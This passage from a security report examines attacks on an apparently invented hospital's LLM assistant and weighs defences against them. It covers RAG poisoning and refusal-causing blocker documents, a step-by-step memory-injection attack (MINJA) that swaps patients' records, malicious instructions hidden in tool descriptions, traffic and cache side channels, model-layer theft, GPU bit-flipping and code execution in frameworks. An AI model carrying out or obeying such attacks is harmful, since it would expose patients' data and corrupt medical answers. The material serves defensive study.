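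Researchers disagree about whether poisoning retrieved data counts as prompt injection. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, separate their attack from prompt injection because it relies on false knowledge instead of instructions. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, count all poisoning of RAG systems as indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text reaches the prompt through somebody else's data. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, distinguishes documents that serve as misleading evidence from documents that carry instructions. Classifying attacks by how they influence the model is more useful to defenders than classifying them by how the text reaches the prompt, since a model that ignores every instruction in a document can still base its answer on the document's false claims.

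Some documents are hard to classify as either knowledge poisoning or prompt injection. For example, a letter might state that everything in the patient's record is private and that nobody may pass it on, which works like an order to refuse. The letter has poisoned the model's knowledge if the model treats the claim as fact and applies its own privacy rules, but it is a prompt injection if the model treats the sentence as a command. The refusal looks the same in both cases. A researcher could try the letter on a model trained to ignore orders in documents. If that model also refused, it would be unlikely that it was following a command.

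A defence should preferably handle both false passages and malicious instructions in retrieved text. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) proposes a defence for web search and tests it once with a false passage and once with an instruction to give a wrong answer.

### What a planted passage has to do

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a planted passage. The search must return it, so its vector must be among the k closest to the question's vector. The model must then give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage. These conditions can conflict. For example, a copy of the question would rank very high in the search but contain no answer for the model to repeat.

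Each poisoned passage has two parts. The first is about 30 words that GPT-4 writes in support of the false answer, and a program checks that a model reading only those words gives that answer. The second is text that matches the question. An attacker without access to the embedding model uses the question itself, while one with white-box access can adjust this text to bring the passage's vector closer to the question's.

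Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions for each of three collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web texts). For each question, they planted five passages and the system retrieved five. When the attacker had no access to the embedding model, the attack succeeded on 88–99% of questions across eight language models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The table shows how often different planted texts made PaLM 2 give the false answer.

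| Content of the planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| The question and the false statement | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| An order that includes the question | 62% | 93% | 71% |

The false statement alone did well because text about the right subject often ranks high without any help. Ordinary misinformation can therefore meet both conditions by accident.

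Five planted passages among millions can have a large effect because the model reads only what the search returns. In the Natural Questions test, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model saw almost no true evidence. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber those containing the correct answer, and proposes another attack, CorruptRAG. This argument is consistent with the 41% success rate if most of the other 45 passages didn't contain the correct answer.

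The planted passages changed none of the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions when the attacker had no access to the embedding model. A hospital that monitors only average accuracy would therefore miss the planted passages.

### Conditions in real systems

Later researchers have criticised these tests as too easy for the attacker. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, while attack studies often use texts too short to split. Splitting could separate the words that match the question from the false statement. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) studies systems in which a second program reorders the search results before the model receives them, so a planted passage that was retrieved may still be dropped.

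*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* criticizes many attacks for depending on knowledge of the user's query. Zou and colleagues' results suggest that the query's exact wording matters less than its subject. When they had GPT-4 reword the questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attacker still has to guess what people will ask, but this is easier when the users are doctors, who ask many predictable questions.

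At Saint-Luc, an attacker might not need to write text that matches the question, because a new referral letter could reach the model just by being recent. The hospital's procedures are harder to poison because an outsider can't normally edit them, though an employee might be able to.

### Documents that block answers

An attacker who wants to hide information may only need to make the model refuse to answer. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives readers nothing to fact-check, and models refuse often enough that one more refusal looks normal.

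Shafran and colleagues call a planted text that causes a refusal a blocker document. It begins with the targeted question, so that retrieval returns it, and continues with 50 tokens chosen by trial and error. In each round, a program tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each version in the database, and keeps the version that brings the answer closest to a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or the embedding model. The process took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions per blocker, which a hospital that watches its query logs should notice.

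The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, two embedding models, and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One blocker among five retrieved documents stopped 28–73% of the answers the system had given without it. The same blockers stopped only 0–13% of answers from eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers developed directly against three commercial models stopped one to three answers out of ten, but this test was too small to show how vulnerable those models are.

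Shafran and colleagues also tried blockers that instruct the model to refuse. They tested both kinds of blocker against StruQ and SecAlign, two fine-tuning methods that teach a model to ignore instructions in documents. The table shows the share of answers blocked when the attacker wanted the model to claim it lacked information.

| Model | Defence | Blocker without an order | Blocker with an order |
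|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 60% | 45% |
| | StruQ | 80% | 60% |
| | SecAlign | 15% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 35% | 55% |
| | StruQ | 40% | 15% |
| | SecAlign | 5% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 35% | 70% |
| | StruQ | 50% | 20% |
| | SecAlign | 5% | 0% |

On Llama 3 and Mistral, StruQ stopped most of the orders but none of the blocking by documents without orders, which supports treating the two as different attacks. On the older Llama it didn't stop the orders either, although Shafran and colleagues write that StruQ defeats them. SecAlign greatly reduced both attacks, so whether a document contains an order doesn't predict every result. Each figure comes from 20 questions, so one question changes it by five points.

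The blockers without instructions are also mostly gibberish rather than false statements, which makes them easy to detect. Their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. Zou and colleagues' passages mostly passed a similar check because GPT-4 had written them. When Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 write fluent blockers, these stopped only 1–53% of answers. For now, attackers seem to have to choose between a blocker that works well and one that looks normal.

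Rewording the question reduced blocking to 2–16%. However, without an attack, rewording made the system fail on 5–14% of questions it had answered in their original form.

Llama 2 7B, which several safety benchmarks rated above the other small models, was the easiest to block. Safer models are plausibly easier to block because the attack exploits a model's readiness to refuse, but the comparison covered very few models.

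### Small changes to genuine documents

An attacker can also slightly damage a genuine document instead of planting a new one. GARAG, a 2024 attack by Cho and colleagues, makes small changes such as typos using a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants, keeps the most successful and combines them. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) uses a small language model to choose replacement words. It scores each version by how likely the model is to answer wrongly and how similar the text remains to the question. These two criteria closely match Zou and colleagues' two conditions.

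*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, says that filters based on rules or on consistency of meaning often miss such changes. They could also happen at the hospital by accident. If the program that converts PDF letters to text drops a decimal point, 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg, and the sentence still reads normally.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), which studies health questions, notes that some attacks on RAG assume white-box access to the search system. An outsider would find that access hard to get at many hospitals, though easier if the hospital uses a public embedding model.

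### Memories that mislead later sessions

Many agents use long-term memory as a collection of worked examples. When a request arrives, the agent finds the most similar past requests and adds them to the prompt, along with the reasoning it used for them. AgentPoison (2024) inserts bad examples into this memory. The attacker must be able to write to the memory directly, as *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out.

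Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can do it just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data are now under B's name.
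2. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it in its reasoning and looks up B. It then saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions, each time with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier examples and keeps making the same mistake.
4. Eventually the attacker leaves the claim out. The memory now holds ordinary questions about A with reasoning that leads to B.
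5. A doctor asks about A. The agent retrieves these examples and copies their reasoning.

This is another mixed case. The text added in step 1 makes a false claim and suggests what the agent should do about it, so the attack starts close to prompt injection. By step 5, the doctor's prompt doesn't need to contain any instructions, because the agent is following what look like its own past successes.

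Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. They measured injection success, the share of the attacker's questions that produced the bad reasoning, and attack success, the share of victims' later questions that produced it.

| Agent and task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, swapping patients (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, swapping medicines (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
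| Web shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rate is 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. The attack rate is the better guide to harm, because a bad memory has no effect until the agent retrieves and follows it.

The memories in these tests were small. The health agent started with four records, then received 15 questions from the attacker and 50 from ordinary users, so more than a fifth of its records came from the attacker. In another test with three pairs of patients, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but attack success stayed above 80% on eICU and web shopping.

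Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III differs because its questions are short and similar for every patient, so the agent may retrieve harmless records instead of malicious ones. The hospital's memory would probably behave the same way, since doctors ask similar questions about every patient. But a thousand notes about abbreviations wouldn't weaken an attack on prescriptions, because the agent wouldn't retrieve those notes for questions about prescriptions.

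*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the original evaluation as largely idealised and tests the attack under more realistic conditions. According to *SMSR* (2026), researchers have since confirmed that the attack is less successful when the store is already filled with legitimate memories. *SMSR* proposes a defence with a formal guarantee based partly on this effect.

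*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines agents that save false information from web pages and other tools, which lets an attacker plant memories without using the agent. It criticises an earlier attack of this kind, Zombie Agents, for relying on the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* presents EvoBreak, an attack in which each stored experience looks harmless but the combination causes damage. A filter that checks one memory at a time would probably miss it.

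### Detecting and separating memories

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check incoming questions for signs of their attack. When told to look for claims that one patient's data were under another's name, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 in web shopping. When given a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. The general instruction worked much better on eICU, where GPT-4o caught 121 of 135 attack questions and flagged only three of 50 harmless ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that such checks have a fundamental limitation, but the eICU result suggests that they can be useful for some tasks.

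Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack as described. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that is much harder than asking a few questions. The invented hospital can easily keep Dr A's preferences separate. But its notes on the cardiology ward's abbreviations have to be shared to be useful, so a person should approve changes to them.

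### Failures without an attacker

Bad sources can mislead the assistant even when nobody is attacking it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages.

Old documents cause a similar problem. The old and new versions of a dosing procedure have nearly the same wording, so if both remain in the index, a similarity search may retrieve either one. The index can also lag behind its sources. If the hospital updates it every night, a correction made at 8 a.m. may not reach the assistant until the next day. Showing the date of each source helps only a little, because a doctor can't tell from the date that a newer version exists. The hospital should remove replaced procedures from the index and add urgent corrections immediately.

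When an assistant relies on a single index, one fault can affect every answer. Doctors would notice if the index stopped working altogether, but they could easily miss a partial failure. For example, if the converter can't read scanned letters from one clinic, those letters never enter the index. The assistant may then report that a patient has no history of seizures when one of the missing letters records it. A log of documents that failed to load would reveal the gap. Doctors also need a way to search the record without the assistant.

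Access control matters because the program that builds the index has to read every document. If the assistant searches with that program's access rights, a ward clerk could get answers drawn from documents he isn't allowed to open. Telling the model not to reveal private text isn't enough, because the text is already in its prompt. Saint-Luc's assistant avoids this problem by searching with the doctor's rights.

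Each passage in a vector index needs the same permissions as the document it came from, and those permissions have to change when somebody moves to another hospital ward. The software should also apply them before it picks the passages closest to a query. Otherwise, it might pick five passages, remove all five because a clerk isn't allowed to see them, and return nothing even though the index holds others the clerk could read.

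Saved memories can bypass these rules. If the assistant saves a note during a psychiatrist's session and later shows it to the whole ward, the note may reveal a diagnosis even though the original letter is still restricted. Each note's permissions should therefore be at least as strict as those of its source documents. Weak access control can also help attackers, and Xiang and colleagues cite a case in which it left Microsoft Copilot open to hijacking.

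### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, stops a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. If ten passages are split into ten groups, one planted passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

Correct answers can use different words, so combining them is harder than counting votes. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword once per answer, and gives the model only the common ones for its final answer. As a simplified example, suppose a keyword has to appear in at least three answers. One planted passage can raise a false keyword's count by one and, by pushing a genuine passage out of the top ten, lower a true keyword's count by one. A true keyword that appeared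 in four answers still passes with three, and a false keyword that appeared in no genuine answer fails with one.

The other version averages the groups' next-token probabilities at each step. Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, one group out of ten can change the average for any token by at most 0.1.

The guarantee is that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that an attacker could cause by planting up to k′ passages. Here a is the correct answer, M scores the response against it, and τ is the lowest score the attacker can force. For a factual question, M is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, so τ = 1 means that the response stays right. The guarantee covers any planted text in any position, even if the attacker knows the defence and all the documents.

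On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary RAG system, so the defence did not reduce accuracy in that test. It could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of the questions. Nearly half of its correct answers therefore had no guarantee, though an attacker could not necessarily change all of them. Across the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried, RobustRAG reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

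The guarantee assumes that few of the retrieved passages are malicious, and the main experiments allowed one in ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to control most of the top results. It is less realistic for a small internal store, where an employee could add several documents. If somebody planted five passages per question, as Zou and colleagues did, half of the ten retrieved passages could be malicious. No method could then find the right answer from the passages alone, because that requires more useful genuine passages than malicious ones.

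Answering from each passage separately also works badly for some questions. Determining whether a patient's kidney function has fallen requires comparing two letters, which the model can't do if it reads them separately. Grouping more passages together would help, but a planted passage would then affect more of the genuine text. The extra runs of the model also take computing time.

The problem is more serious for patient records, because an important fact may appear only once. If only one of a patient's ten letters mentions a penicillin allergy, a rule that requires three mentions would leave it out. RobustRAG is therefore much better suited to general medical questions, which many papers answer, than to summarizing a patient's record.

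### Checking where documents come from

For patient records, the hospital would do better to check who wrote each document. Xiang and colleagues treat dates and search rankings as unreliable because an attacker can manipulate them. That is sensible on the web, but the hospital's electronic signatures and change logs are much harder to fake. The assistant could label statements that come only from outside letters, show conflicting statements side by side, and require a doctor's approval before a new outside letter overrides a signed hospital note.

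Signatures don't protect against mistakes or dishonest employees, so the hospital still needs other checks. *RevPRAG* (2024) examines the model's internal activations for signs of poisoning, which is practical for a hospital that runs its own model.

### The amount of research in 2026

In February 2024, Zou and colleagues called the security of RAG largely unexplored. By November, *RevPRAG* described attacks on it as "widely studied". In 2025, De Maio and colleagues cited only three papers under dependency risks, although at least four papers on poisoning or defending retrieval had appeared in 2024 alone. Two reviews of RAG security appeared in 2026 and researchers regularly publish new attacks, so knowledge poisoning is no longer under-studied.

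Memory poisoning is a newer subject. Dong and colleagues called it severely underexplored in March 2025, and later that year *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) included it among the main attacks on agents. At least five papers on it appeared between January and August 2026. One of them, *MemPoison* (2026), provides a benchmark of 1,227 cases and tests ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three memory designs. Its benchmark starts to fill the gap that Chu reported.

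Defences for memory are even less developed. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes dedicated work on these defences as limited and mostly aimed at attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA. Stale documents, incomplete indexes and missing permissions get little attention in the attack studies, though a hospital is probably more likely to encounter them than a planted passage.

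## Leaks through APIs and shared serving hardware

Even if the hospital sets every document's permissions correctly, information can leak while the model answers a question. If the hospital replaced its own server with a commercial API, doctors' questions would cross the internet to machines shared with thousands of other customers, and an eavesdropper could see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. The provider would also reuse work between requests to save money, so one customer's answers could arrive faster because of what another had sent.

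### Reading answers from message sizes

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The usual internet encryption, TLS, adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so an eavesdropper can subtract that constant to get the token's length. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, and the eavesdropper can then subtract the previous message's size instead.

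In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) turned these lengths back into text. Their attacker only observes the traffic, for example from the same Wi-Fi network or from inside an internet provider. The lengths alone fit too many sentences to identify the right one. Two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, already allow about 800,000 combinations. The researchers therefore trained language models to translate lengths into sentences, using each guessed sentence as context for the next. They also trained the models on sample answers from the target assistant, because assistants tend to reuse the same phrases.

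Weiss and colleagues report reconstructing 29% of responses accurately and inferring the topic of 55%. Those figures are for opening sentences, which are the easiest to reconstruct. Over whole answers, they inferred the topic only about 38% of the time. The test for a correct topic was also lenient, and counted it as a success when a sentence about alcohol harming the liver was reconstructed as one about alcohol harming sleep. An eavesdropper on the hospital would often learn the general subject but get the medical details wrong.

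### Recognising a topic

Some providers send several tokens in each message, which hides each token's length. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that an eavesdropper can still recognise a topic from the sequence of message sizes and delays. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained programs to tell the two groups apart.

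They scored the programs by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the program flags. A score of 100% means the program ranks every on-topic conversation above all the others. The best program scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models according to the paper's results table, although the paper's text gives 17. Scores were 82–84% for Google's models and 71–78% for Amazon's.

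McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or didn't reply. All the results predate the fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed message, as Cloudflare did after the attack by Weiss and colleagues.

### False alarms on rare topics

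A high score doesn't mean that most alarms are correct. Take a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is about the topic, and a detector that catches every one of them but has a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags all 100 conversations on the topic and 9,999 of the other 999,900. The precision is

100 / (100 + 9,999) ≈ 1%,

so 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If one conversation in 100 were about the topic, as might happen with a common illness at a hospital, about half the alarms would be correct.

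McDonald and Bar Or project much better results. If one conversation in 10,000 is a target, they report 100% precision for 17 models with a detector that catches a fifth of the targets. This projection rests on very little data. Their lower figures imply that each test contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations, since one false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5% precision they list for several models at 50% recall. With no false alarms in 2,300 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

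Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the precision figures are projections but still calls the attack a practical threat. It may be one for people who are monitored over a long time. In the worked example, each alarm multiplies the odds by 100, so two alarms about someone who asks about the topic repeatedly would raise the probability that they are asking about it from one in 10,000 to about one-half. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the person's ordinary questions resembled the topic.

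For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Their program identified which model was in use with 97.7% accuracy. It was less accurate at distinguishing six kinds of request, such as summarising and writing code. The abstract gives 76.7% for this task, but the detailed tables give 67% from the answers alone, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers ran the models on their own server and let the program choose from a known list, so accuracy on the open internet would probably be lower.

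They also tested groups of agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning. Traffic from a single agent revealed the kind of task 66.5–78% of the time. Traffic from all the agents revealed it 83% of the time, but this fell to 52% when the agents were organised differently from those in the training data.

Speculative decoding can also leak information. The server drafts several tokens using little compute, then the main model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so more tokens arrive at once. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that used this pattern to recognise queries with over 90% accuracy. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe a similar leak from public services.

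### A cache shared between customers

Providers often keep the KV cache after a request ends. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored results and processes only the rest of the prompt, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. When all customers share one cache, a customer can infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text.

An ordinary customer account is enough for this attack. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for new random prompts, and counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million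 tests.

An audit detected prompt caching at eight API providers. At seven, including OpenAI, at least one service shared its cache among all customers. The average precision for recognising a cached prompt was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The audit probably missed some caches, because DeepSeek said it used one but its response times showed no sign of it.

This attack confirms a guessed prompt, which is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to extend a guess one token at a time but couldn't reliably detect a single extra matching token. Their test prompts also entered the cache, which made repeated measurements unreliable. Song and colleagues had reconstructed prompts in a simulation, but they needed more than 200 measurements per token, no network delay and a way to clear the cache. *Mirage* (2026) lists other attacks that recover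 prompts, including PromptPeek, which tries possible continuations on a server with a shared cache.

A standard form is the easiest target, because the attacker knows everything except what the user filled in. But the attacker's prompt has to match all the text before the unknown field exactly. A diagnosis near the top of a long standard prompt would therefore be more exposed than one that follows twenty private letters. Short forms are harder to attack, since accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

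Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding service. Gu and colleagues didn't count cache sharing within an organisation as a flaw, because OpenAI and Anthropic had documented it. But if a hospital uses a single account, a clerk could in principle test guesses about a psychiatrist's prompts.

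### Stealing one layer of a model

The same audit showed that OpenAI's embedding model must be built like GPT-2 rather than BERT. The model reuses the start of a prompt, which works only if each token's values don't depend on later tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered actual model weights using only a customer's API access.

A language model's last step turns a vector g of h numbers into a vector z that has one score for each token in the vocabulary:

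z = Wg.

The projection matrix W has a row for each token and h columns, where h is the model's width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but widths are typically a few thousand. Each score vector is a combination of W's columns, so the vectors span at most h dimensions however many prompts the attacker sends. An attacker who collects more than h score vectors can count the independent dimensions to find the width. A standard matrix decomposition then gives W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

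The APIs didn't return raw scores. They returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and they let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside R, the token that would normally come first. If y is the returned log-probability, then for each of the four tokens i

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

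Each request therefore reveals four scores relative to R, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrices of its ada and babbage models for $4 and $12, respectively. OpenAI confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but chose not to do so.

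The attack recovers only one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers before it. They also ask whether the attack is any worse than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The direct risk to the hospital, which would be only a customer, is very small.

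### Flipping bits in a graphics processor

Sharing hardware can also threaten a model's integrity, because a Rowhammer attack can flip bits in the memory that holds its weights. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping one bit, the highest in the exponent, turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory and reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) describes three further attacks. One, GPUBreach, gave the attacker control of the whole system by changing the tables that control access to memory. That could do more harm than damaged weights, because the attacker could presumably read patient data too.

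The attacker has to run their own program on the graphics processor whose memory holds the victim's model. Sending prompts through an API isn't enough. The hospital would be exposed if it shared a rented processor with other customers, or if an intruder already had an account on its server. Renting whole processors would keep other customers' programs away from the model's memory.

Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors, had been enough to stop the four earlier attacks, which flipped only tens of bits in each memory bank. *GPUThor* uses less regular access patterns to flip more bits and targets processors with this protection switched on. Error correction is still worth using, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it alone. It could also periodically compare the weights in memory with the original file and reload them if they differ.

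### Protection and cost

The table compares defences against the three kinds of leak. The percentages are the topic detector's scores before and after McDonald and Bar Or applied each defence.

| Defence | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% on GPT-4o mini, much better on most other models tested | Text appears in bursts |
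| Dummy messages | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Separate cache for each user | Removes cache leaks between users | No savings on text that users share |
| Delaying replies that use the cache | Hides the difference in speed if the delay matches | Users lose the faster reply |
| No bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Makes stealing the layer about ten times dearer | Some software needs both |

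Padding hides the length of a single token better than that of a whole answer. If each message gets 0 to 15 extra characters at random, the variation largely averages out over 500 tokens, and an eavesdropper can still estimate the answer's length to within about 5%. Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit, which is plausible for rare topics. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against Microsoft's own GPT-4o mini service, but a detector that caught a tenth of the targets had a projected precision of only 2.3%.

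Batching adds little overhead and works well on most models, but McDonald and Bar Or couldn't explain why it helped GPT-4o mini so little. The hospital could also wait for the complete answer instead of streaming it. A doctor would wait about six seconds for a 500-token summary, and the eavesdropper would see only its total size and delay. Padding the summary to a multiple of a fixed size would hide most of the remaining information.

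Separate caches give the most complete protection in the table, but researchers disagree about how much the lost sharing matters. Gu and colleagues expect little loss because strangers seldom send prompts with the same long beginning, whereas *Mirage* counts the loss as a real drawback. Both can be right, depending on who the users are. Doctors at one hospital may all send the same long instructions before each question, so they would lose more from separate caches than unrelated customers would. A sensible compromise is to share the cache for those instructions and separate everything that contains patient data.

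A hospital that needs only text loses little if the API returns less detailed outputs. Hiding the log-probabilities also makes it harder to infer a hidden prompt from the output. But an attacker can still steal a layer of the model if customers can add a bias. Carlini and colleagues found a version of the attack that uses only the chosen tokens, though it needs about 15 times as many requests. Removing the bias setting would stop this version, but some developers use the setting to control a model's wording. Rate limits would slow an attacker who has only a few accounts.

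### The amount of research in 2026

Side channels in language model services are no longer under-studied, judging by the number of primary studies. In 2025, De Maio and colleagues cited only six papers on API security, and McDonald and Bar Or described four earlier side-channel attacks on language models, all from 2024. Cache timing has since become a busy topic, with at least four papers in 2026. These include the defences *CacheSolidarity* and *Governing the KV Cache*, and *Where the Savings Go*, which examines the limits of hiding cache hits from other customers. Traffic analysis now has a public benchmark, and *GPUThor* counts four earlier Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors.

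Evidence from live services is more limited and quickly goes out of date. The cache audit dates from 2024, and the tests of 28 commercial models came before the providers' fixes, so neither reliably shows what those services leak now.

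## Flaws in software, packages and model files

To flip bits in the hospital's graphics processor, an attacker first has to run a program on its server. The hospital may do that part itself, by installing a package or loading a model file that contains somebody else's code. Its assistant depends on at least six kinds of outside component:

| Component | Job in the hospital | Effect when installed or loaded |
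|---|---|---|
| Orchestration framework | Links the model to documents, databases and other programs | Runs code, sometimes including code the model wrote |
| Serving engine | Runs the model on the graphics processors | Runs code that handles every prompt |
| Code packages | Do small jobs such as turning PDF letters into text | Run code on first use, and often during installation |
| Model weights | Determine the model's answers | Change behaviour, and in some file formats also run code |
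| Adapter | Adds the hospital's fine-tuning to a downloaded model | Same as weights |
| Tool server | Offers the assistant functions such as booking a scan | Runs code, and adds its own text to the prompt |

A fault in any of these can expose patients without anyone attacking the model. Moia and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details because of problems in its open-source dependencies.

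### When an application runs the model's code

Language models make mistakes in long calculations, so some applications have the model write a short program and then run it. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves users' maths problems this way. A user could get the model to write code that encrypts the site's database or returns its contents, and the site would run it. The hospital would face the same risk if its assistant analysed tables of blood results for doctors by writing and running code. The malicious request could also come from a planted document.

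Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for this flaw in 11 frameworks (RCE stands for remote code execution). They count a framework function as vulnerable if it takes a user's input, involves a language model, and executes either the model's answer or the input itself. Their program traced chains of calls from the functions app developers use to functions that execute text as code. The chains were short, averaging between two and six calls.

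Researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in ten of the eleven frameworks they examined. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The other framework, Auto-GPT, ran the model's code in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. A prompt was enough to trigger 17 of the flaws. Two others required the application to load a malicious file, and one required a direct web request.

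Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public apps that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. They broke into 17, and on 14 of those they could take full control of the server. Among the other 34 apps, 13 didn't work properly and ten couldn't run code. Without those 23, the attacks succeeded on 17 of 28. They chose the sample to find this flaw, so the result doesn't estimate the success rate against assistants that only summarise letters.

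### Serving engines and tool servers

Model output can also reach unsafe code inside a serving engine. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 advisory from the developers of vLLM, a popular engine, about remote code execution in its tool call parser for Qwen3-Coder. A tool call parser converts the model's text into a request to another program. Security reviewers can easily overlook it because it looks like a formatting step.

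Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer functions to a model. The tool server supplies a description of each function, and the agent's software adds these to the prompt so the model can choose which function to use. A malicious server can hide instructions in its descriptions, and according to Chu, the agent can't tell it apart from a legitimate one. For example, a server that books scans could get the assistant to attach a patient's full history to every booking. Checking the descriptions once before connecting wouldn't be enough, because the server's owner can change them later.

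Chu cites an espionage campaign and a vulnerability in a browser extension for Claude as evidence that attackers already exploit agents' tools and the wider ecosystem of packages and plug-ins. The spies used an AI system to run their campaign, and the vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could exploit, so neither is a documented case of a malicious tool server.

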